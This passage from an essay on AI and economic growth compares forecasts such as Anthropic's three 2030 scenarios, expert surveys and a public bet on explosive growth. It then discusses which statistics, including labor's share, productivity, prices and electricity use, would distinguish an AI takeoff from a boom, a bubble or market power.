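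We can't use the formula to judge whether growth will explode, whatever numbers we put into it. Even if AI did every task for free, the formula would give a gain equal to labor's share of costs, which is 57% on Aghion and Bunel's figure, or 4.6% a year over ten years. The formula is reliable only for small savings, and it leaves out new products, faster research and machines that build more machines.

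### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same formula and adds investment, wages and unemployment. It attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see AI's prospects. The paper carries the usual disclaimer that its views are the authors' own.

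Each scenario describes the American economy at the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
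| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. Judging by what people use Claude for at work, AI could affect 14% of tasks. People used AI about 10% of the time on those tasks, or for about 1.4% of all work. Acemoglu expected AI to affect 4.6% of tasks by 2034. Even the modest scenario nearly reaches that share by 2030, about four years early.

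The extreme scenario's inputs give much less than 15% growth in the simple formula. They raise TFP by about 13% over six years, or 2.1% a year. TFP grows faster at the end, by 7.3% in the final year, because AI's abilities and use both spread along an S-shaped curve that is steep by then.

Most of the rest comes from investment. In the model, the American capital stock in January 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Capital in the model is normally worth about 3.5 times annual GDP, so the extra capital comes to roughly $65 trillion. By comparison, Wachter and Wachter's highest scenario has $12.8 trillion of AI equipment worldwide after 2030.

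Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than past saving rates would allow. They reason that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can finance from abroad and build in a year or two. When they make capital harder to add, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% above the path without AI instead of 32%. Even the 21% gain requires almost $40 trillion of extra capital in under four years, which seems to me the least believable part of the scenario.

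Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45% while GDP rises by about a third, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI. All of the gain goes to owners of capital. Wages end up 11.5% lower than without AI in "cognitive" jobs, such as management, sales and office work, and 34% higher in all other jobs.

Faster research contributes very little, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030 in the extreme scenario. The model sets research spending as a share of GDP, so research grows only as fast as the economy does, and a one-time rise in research takes decades to have its full effect. The model accounts for self-improving AI only through the productivity gains it assumes. Korinek and colleagues point out that their model therefore cannot produce a singularity, and they call their estimate of the contribution from faster research a likely lower bound.

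They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. Without robots, AI can take over at most the 62% of work that is cognitive. In the extreme scenario, it does 30% of all work by 2030, nearly half of that limit. Once AI had taken over the rest of the cognitive work, growth would have to slow unless AI kept getting much better at the same tasks, so the scenario is closer to an enormous one-time gain than to a growth singularity.

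The economists who reviewed the paper also disagreed about it. The interactive version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, lists unresolved criticisms. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

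The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) objects to starting from what AI can supply, and says few economists ask what the higher productivity would be for. The model leaves out any shortage of demand, which matters most in the extreme scenario, where buyers would have to want a third more output within a few years. The same article likens 15.4% growth to China's long boom. This comparison makes the scenario look more plausible than it should, since even the peak growth rates of the East Asian economies were nearer 12%.

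### What people at AI companies expect

Moll and Imas collect some much higher figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to allow for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

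Amodei and Aschenbrenner both said growth "could" reach the rates they gave, whereas Acemoglu gave a best estimate, so putting their figures on one chart will exaggerate the disagreement. Moll and Imas take Douglas's even vaguer remark to mean growth of 100% a year, but it could also mean two doublings over the decade, which would need only 15% a year.

Moll and Imas suspect that people in the industry extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI really is changing everything, to the rest of the economy, most of which looks different. They also mention wishful thinking and the appeal of elegant growth theory. Economists could be making the opposite mistake, since they have spent their careers studying an economy that grows 2% a year.

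### A survey that holds AI progress fixed

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people what they expected from the economy, and then what they would expect if AI progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability, and robots can work in any home or factory.

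The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The table gives each group's median forecast of average yearly GDP growth.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress | Growth, 2025–29 | If AI progress is rapid | Growth, 2045–49 | If AI progress is rapid |
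|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The AI experts were hardly more optimistic than the economists about AI progress, and their growth forecasts were far below Amodei's. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

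The forecasts for 2025–29 could hide a late jump in growth, because they are five-year averages and AI reaches the level of the rapid scenario only by the end of 2030. If growth ran at 2% for four years and then jumped to 10%, the average would be 3.6%, close to the answers in the table.

The forecasts for 2045–49 don't have this problem. The median economist expects growth of only 3.5% about 15 years after machines overtake people at most tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, economists cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy. Several said that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth.

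Those are good reasons to expect a delay, but weaker reasons to expect growth of 3.5% two decades on. In most models in this literature, machines that could do nearly everything so cheaply would raise growth far more, unless the remaining human tasks or a lack of demand held it back. The economists were unsure themselves, and their typical 80% range for growth around 2050 in the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%. The AI experts' combined forecasts gave roughly a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

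Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers had classed just two of the 69 economists as well known. The survey also closed in February 2026, before the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic in October.

### A bet at four to one

In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho bet against three people who think explosive growth could come soon: the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against Moll and Ho's $240,000 and wins if American GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033.

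The calculation counts only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. The amounts rise with consumer prices. Neither side has to set money aside, so each must trust the other to pay. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

Anthropic's extreme scenario would probably win MacAskill the bet. Its 15.4% growth rate is logarithmic, which equals 16.6% as an ordinary percentage, and subtracting population growth would lower that by only a fraction of a percentage point.

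At four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain $10,000 on average by taking MacAskill's side, while someone who thinks it is 5% expects to gain $7,500 by taking Moll's. Both can accept the same odds because they disagree, so 20% is better read as a point between their estimates than as either one's estimate.

The break-even chance is itself uncertain, because money may be worth more or less in a world with explosive growth. If everyone is much richer by then and an extra dollar is worth half as much, the break-even chance rises to 33%, so Moll could accept the bet while believing the chance was 30%. If AI has taken a bettor's job and an extra dollar is worth twice as much, the break-even chance falls to 11%. People also bet to draw attention to their views, and anyone who expects great upheaval may doubt that the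 loser will pay.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will soon be able to do nearly all human work, and a 90% chance that explosive growth would follow. Ben thinks there is a 90% chance of such AI but a 20% chance that explosive growth would follow. Both put the chance of explosive growth by this route at 18%. If the AI arrives, Ana's estimate rises to 90% and Ben's to 20%.

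According to Karger and colleagues, Cunningham thinks most forecasters broadly agree on how an economy would respond to very powerful AI but disagree on whether it will arrive. The published forecasts fit this fairly well. Acemoglu has AI affecting less than 5% of tasks, while Korinek and Suh model AI that does all of them. Korinek and colleagues get between 1.6% and 32% extra GDP from one model by changing what AI can do and how people use it.

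Karger and colleagues surveyed experts and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less about the pace of AI progress. Views also differed more within each group than between groups. Moll and Imas, for example, believe that an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, but they doubt its economic effects.

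Both findings can be right, because Cunningham compared published forecasts that start from different assumptions about AI, while Karger and colleagues asked people to accept the same assumptions. Whether a disagreement is about AI or about economics also depends on how adoption is classified. In the survey, a scenario describes only what AI can do, so slow adoption by firms counts as an economic effect. In Anthropic's model, adoption is one of the inputs that describe AI.

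The survey is better evidence about why people disagree today because it draws on their own answers. It also suggests that better AI alone won't resolve the disagreement.

More debate may not settle the disagreement. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 2023) made predictions and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster's probability that world output would grow more than 15% in a single year before 2100 fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert's began and ended at 25% (Asterisk, *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?*, 2026).

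The institute then had 22 people with opposing views on AI each spend 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, until they could summarize them to their opponents' satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge.

In the essay, a skeptic who has argued about explosive growth for years concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people mostly keep the beliefs they started with. Using the tournament's numbers, moving someone from 2.5% to 25% would take evidence 13 times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't. Evidence twice as likely would move that person only to about 5%, and someone who started at 25% to 40%.

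Growth models rarely provide evidence that strong. A skeptic can use Jones and Tonetti's model, the essay's main example, to see which assumptions lead to explosive growth, but a skeptic who finds those assumptions implausible has little reason to change their mind.

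## Which future readings should change our minds?

Debate has not settled whether a growth singularity is near. New data could, but only if a singularity would produce readings that would not occur under the other accounts. The table compares five accounts of the next few years. Its entries are typical patterns with exceptions, and more than one account can be true at once.

| | AI-driven takeoff | Ordinary technology boom | Investment bubble | Rising market power | Return to slow growth |
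|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Keeps speeding up | Rises to 3% or so, then levels off | Little change at firms that buy AI | Little change | Falls back toward 1.5% |
| Labor's share of income | Falls quickly in many industries | Little lasting change | Little lasting change | Falls where a few firms dominate | Little change |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Keeps rising | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then falls as equipment wears out | Little change | Levels off |
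| Real interest rates | Probably rise | Rise a little | Rise, then drop in the bust | Little change | Fall |
| Price of AI of a given quality | Keeps falling while sales soar | Falls | Falls below cost, then recovers | Stops falling even if costs fall | Falls slowly |
| Wages | Soar or stagnate, with wide gaps between jobs | Rise with productivity | Rise, then slip | Lag behind productivity | Rise slowly |
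| Electricity use | Grows faster for many years | Grows somewhat faster | Jumps, then stalls | Little change | Grows slowly |

No single row is enough to identify a takeoff. Labor's share also falls when market power rises, and until it bursts, a bubble looks much like a takeoff in the figures for computers and electricity.

### Reading the series together

Labor's share equals hourly pay divided by output per hour, if both are measured in the same prices. Its percentage change is therefore roughly pay growth minus productivity growth. Suppose labor's share falls two percentage points in a year from its current 52.7%, a 3.8% drop. If productivity grows 1.5%, hourly pay must fall about 2.3%. Workers lose and the economy produces little extra, which points to market power. If productivity instead grows 8%, hourly pay rises about 4% even though labor's share falls just as fast. That pattern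 across many industries would point to automation.

Once we know the other two figures, we learn nothing more from the average wage, but we do from the pay gap between occupations. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is only about 10% higher than it would be without AI. However, pay outside management, sales and office work rises about 50% relative to pay in those jobs.

A technology boom that coincided with rising market power could look like a takeoff, because productivity would grow faster while labor's share of income fell. Counting the industries where labor's share fell would help tell the two apart. Machines that easily replace workers should reduce labor's share across industries as different as hospitals, law firms and warehouses, whereas market power should reduce it mainly in a few industries with growing profit margins.

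Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, suggest watching the gap in productivity growth between industries with high and low exposure to AI. Only a widening gap would count as evidence, because productivity in exposed industries was already growing faster before the recent AI boom. If machines then spread to construction and transportation, productivity growth in those industries should rise too, narrowing the gap. A gap that stays wide for many years would therefore fit an ordinary boom better than a takeoff.

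We can detect a bubble by comparing what firms build with what their customers produce. Data centers full of little-used chips would still raise information capital's share, and building them could raise GDP for a while, though the boost can be small when firms import the equipment. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth in the third quarter as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

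A fall in investment would also be ambiguous. Soto and colleagues note that it could mean builders had met demand, expected lower returns, or found it harder to borrow. If customers kept using more AI while its price fell, builders would probably have met demand. If use fell too, a bubble would be more likely.

The price of AI is hard to track because large customers negotiate private contracts, and a better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for each task. Soto and colleagues therefore publish no AI price series. They track the export prices of Korean memory chips, because Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main kind of memory chip. Those prices help show what AI costs to provide. If that cost fell for years while customers kept paying the same, AI companies would probably have gained market power.

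Another useful combination to watch for is rising unemployment with fast GDP growth, since in an ordinary recession unemployment rises because output falls. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9% while GDP grows 15% a year. Hiring may change before unemployment does. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* argues that unemployment is a late and incomplete measure of disruption, because people who can't find a first job may never enter the workforce.

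### A worked example

We can combine such readings with Bayes' rule. We start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by the chance of getting the reading we saw if that explanation were true, and rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

Each reading covers two years of data. Labor's share "plunges" if it falls by more than one percentage point a year in most industries. Productivity "surges" if it grows more than 4% a year in most industries. The reading is "disappointing" if productivity grows less than 2% a year and labor's share barely changes. All the numbers in the next table are invented.

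| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of a plunge | Chance of a plunge and a surge | Chance of a disappointing reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven takeoff | 10% | 70% | 60% | 15% |
| Ordinary technology boom | 35% | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| Investment bubble | 20% | 15% | 2% | 45% |
| Rising market power | 15% | 50% | 3% | 20% |
| Return to slow growth | 20% | 10% | 1% | 70% |

Suppose we see both a plunge and a surge. For a takeoff, 10% times 60% is 6%. The same calculation for all five explanations gives a total of 8.8%, so the probability of a takeoff is now 6/8.8, or 68%. The results for each possible reading are:

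| Explanation | Plunge, productivity unknown | Plunge and surge | Plunge without a surge | Disappointing reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven takeoff | 28% | 68% | 6% | 4% |
| Ordinary technology boom | 21% | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| Investment bubble | 12% | 5% | 16% | 25% |
| Rising market power | 30% | 5% | 44% | 8% |
| Return to slow growth | 8% | 2% | 11% | 39% |

A plunge in labor's share of income nearly triples the probability of a takeoff if we know nothing about productivity. If we then learn that productivity did not surge, the probability drops to 6%, below where it started, and market power becomes the leading explanation for the plunge.

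The good reading raises the probability of a takeoff by 58 percentage points, while the disappointing one lowers it by only six. This difference isn't a bias toward takeoff, because with these numbers the good reading has only about a 9% chance of occurring, compared with 36% for the disappointing one.

The result depends heavily on how often an ordinary boom produces the same pattern. If it does so 15% of the time instead of 5%, the probability of a takeoff rises only to 49%.

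We can easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose output, output per hour and TFP all speed up, and each change is three times as likely in a takeoff as otherwise. If the three were independent, they would raise a 10% probability of a takeoff to 75%. But if one burst of output caused all three, they would count as one piece of evidence and raise it only to 25%.

Korinek and colleagues report that almost all of the difference between Anthropic's three scenarios appears after 2027, so ordinary growth in 2027 would be weak evidence against even the extreme scenario. Ordinary growth through 2029 would rule that scenario out, but a takeoff in the 2030s would remain possible.

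### How fast would the figures have to move?

Nordhaus found that capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, it rises from 40% in mid-2026 to 54.8% by the start of 2030, which is 4.2 points a year, about nine times as fast. It rises by 1.1 points a year in the substantial scenario and only 0.2 in the modest one. The modest rate is below Nordhaus's trend because the model leaves out whatever caused the earlier rise.

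The extreme scenario would be easy to notice. Suppose one-year averages of capital's share typically lie one point from their trend, with independent errors. The change from one year to the next would then typically differ from the trend by 1.4 points, so a change 2.8 points above the trend would be unusual. The extreme scenario would produce a change that large within about a year. The substantial scenario exceeds the old trend by only 0.6 points a year, so it would take more than four years to stand out as clearly.

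A few months of rapid change prove little. For example, labor's share of income fell more than twice as fast during two quarters of 2026 as in the substantial scenario, largely because of a burst of inflation.

American GDP grew 4.7% in 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom. The substantial scenario has growth of 5.4%. A year above 5% that wasn't a recovery from a slump would therefore be notable, and two or three such years would be hard to dismiss as an ordinary boom.

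Interest rates are a much weaker signal. Even in the extreme scenario, the return on capital rises by only 1.8 percentage points, from 6.5% to 8.3%. Government borrowing could move bond yields that much even if AI had no effect.

### How much warning would there be?

Suppose annual growth rises from 2% to 15% over four years. It could rise by 3.25 percentage points each year, or by about 65% of its previous level each year, which gives 2%, 3.3%, 5.5%, 9.1% and 15%. The second path is closer to what models of a takeoff predict.

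The BEA publishes its second estimate of a quarter's GDP almost two months after the quarter ends. The table assumes that people wait for this estimate and, like the Transformation Tracker, use one-year averages. In the earlier example of how the tracker grades growth, strong evidence started at 4.5%.

| Signal in one-year growth | Steady climb: when it appears | Time left before growth reaches 15% | Accelerating climb: when it appears | Time left before growth reaches 15% |
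|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.5% once | Month 20 | 28 months | Month 29 | 19 months |
| Above 4.5% for three quarters running | Month 26 | 22 months | Month 35 | 13 months |
| Above 8% once | Month 32 | 16 months | Month 41 | 7 months |

A single reading above 4.5% could be a false alarm, so a cautious government might wait for three in a row. It would then have one to two years to prepare. If it waited until growth was too fast to be an ordinary boom, it might have only seven months.

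Because of averaging, the first signal in the steady climb would show growth of about 5.3% when the economy was already growing at an annual pace of about 7.4%. If growth then reached 15% and stayed there, the official one-year figure would take another 14 months to reach it.

Data revisions would matter less. The large revision to productivity in the third quarter of 2026 changed four-quarter growth by only 0.3 percentage points, and a downward revision of that size to GDP growth would not erase the first signal on either path. If chance events lowered one-year growth by 1.5 points, the first signal would arrive three to six months later. Monthly figures for hiring and electricity might reveal a change earlier, but they would also produce more false alarms.

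Nordhaus wrote that the disappearance of labor's share of income was far off and would "flash warning signals", giving people time to think about how society should work. This holds in his simulation, where the change takes decades. A four-year climb would also give signals, but much less time to act on them. One or two years might be enough to expand unemployment insurance, but is probably too short to redesign a tax system that depends on wages.

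The pace of Congress suggests that one or two years can be a short time. Senator Jim Banks introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill mainly about collecting better data, in December 2025. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that he and a Democratic cosponsor were still urging support for it at a hearing in late July. An emergency might make Congress move faster, but lawmakers would first have to agree that the figures showed one.

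### Which new statistics would help?

Many of the recent proposals concern jobs. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026. For the broader question of economic growth, it would also help to measure how much firms use AI, what it costs them and whether it makes them more productive.

*Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag 2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, recommends 11 changes to American statistics. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes better price measures and an index of how heavily each industry and region uses AI. Vipin Arora, the BEA's director, promised in June to release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy during 2026 (Arora 2026). Britain's Office for National Statistics describes its plans for a similar account in *Measuring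 artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

| Gap in current statistics | Proposal | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI use are separate from job records | Goldschlag: link them | Whether firms that use AI hire or cut more workers |
| Surveys count users but not how much they use | Brookings: index of AI use from providers' records | Whether productivity rises where AI use does |
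| Standard accounts don't show AI production separately | Arora: experimental statistics on the AI economy | How much growth comes from building AI |
| Price indexes miss improvements in AI | Brookings: adjust them using test results and reliability | Whether AI is getting cheaper or providers are keeping the gains |
| Quarterly job records omit occupation | Goldschlag: add it | Which kinds of work are shrinking |
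| Turnover statistics don't identify firms that use AI | Goldschlag: add AI questions to the monthly survey | Whether AI reduces hiring before it causes layoffs |

The Brookings index would convert text, images and other AI output into a common unit based on tokens. Brookings argues that if productivity and AI use jump together in an industry, technology is the likely cause. But tokens are a poor measure of work. Windfall Trust points out that coding agents use more tokens per request, so the index could rise even if the agents got no more done.

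Linking firms' AI use to their results would be more informative, though it would not prove cause and effect. Windfall Trust describes a study in which firms that used AI heavily increased their staff by 10% to 12% compared with similar firms. AI may have helped them grow, or growing firms may have had more money to spend on AI. Data from before and after each firm adopted AI would help separate these explanations.

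The PREPARE Act would make employers disclose whether AI played a part in a mass layoff. Those disclosures would miss firms that stop hiring, which may be the more common response. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center told the July hearing that the evidence on young workers in exposed fields fits slower hiring better than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have started before the main generative AI models came out. According to Senator Kelly's office (2026), the AI DATA Act would modernize the survey of hires, quits and layoffs and add AI questions to a Census business survey.

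Palagashvili also asked for timely figures on people who start businesses alone, which could make labor's share easier to interpret. econjared explains in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that it isn't clear whether self-employment income is wages or profit. Suppose workers who earn 3% of all income become freelancers, and statisticians count a third of their earnings as profit. Labor's share falls by one percentage point, even though no machine has replaced anyone and no firm has raised its prices.

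Better price data and linked company records would probably help most in distinguishing automation from market power. Collection should start soon, because a new survey needs several years of ordinary results before anyone can recognize an unusual one. If a yearly survey began at the same time as a steady four-year climb in growth, it would produce only one or two results before the first signal appeared in GDP.
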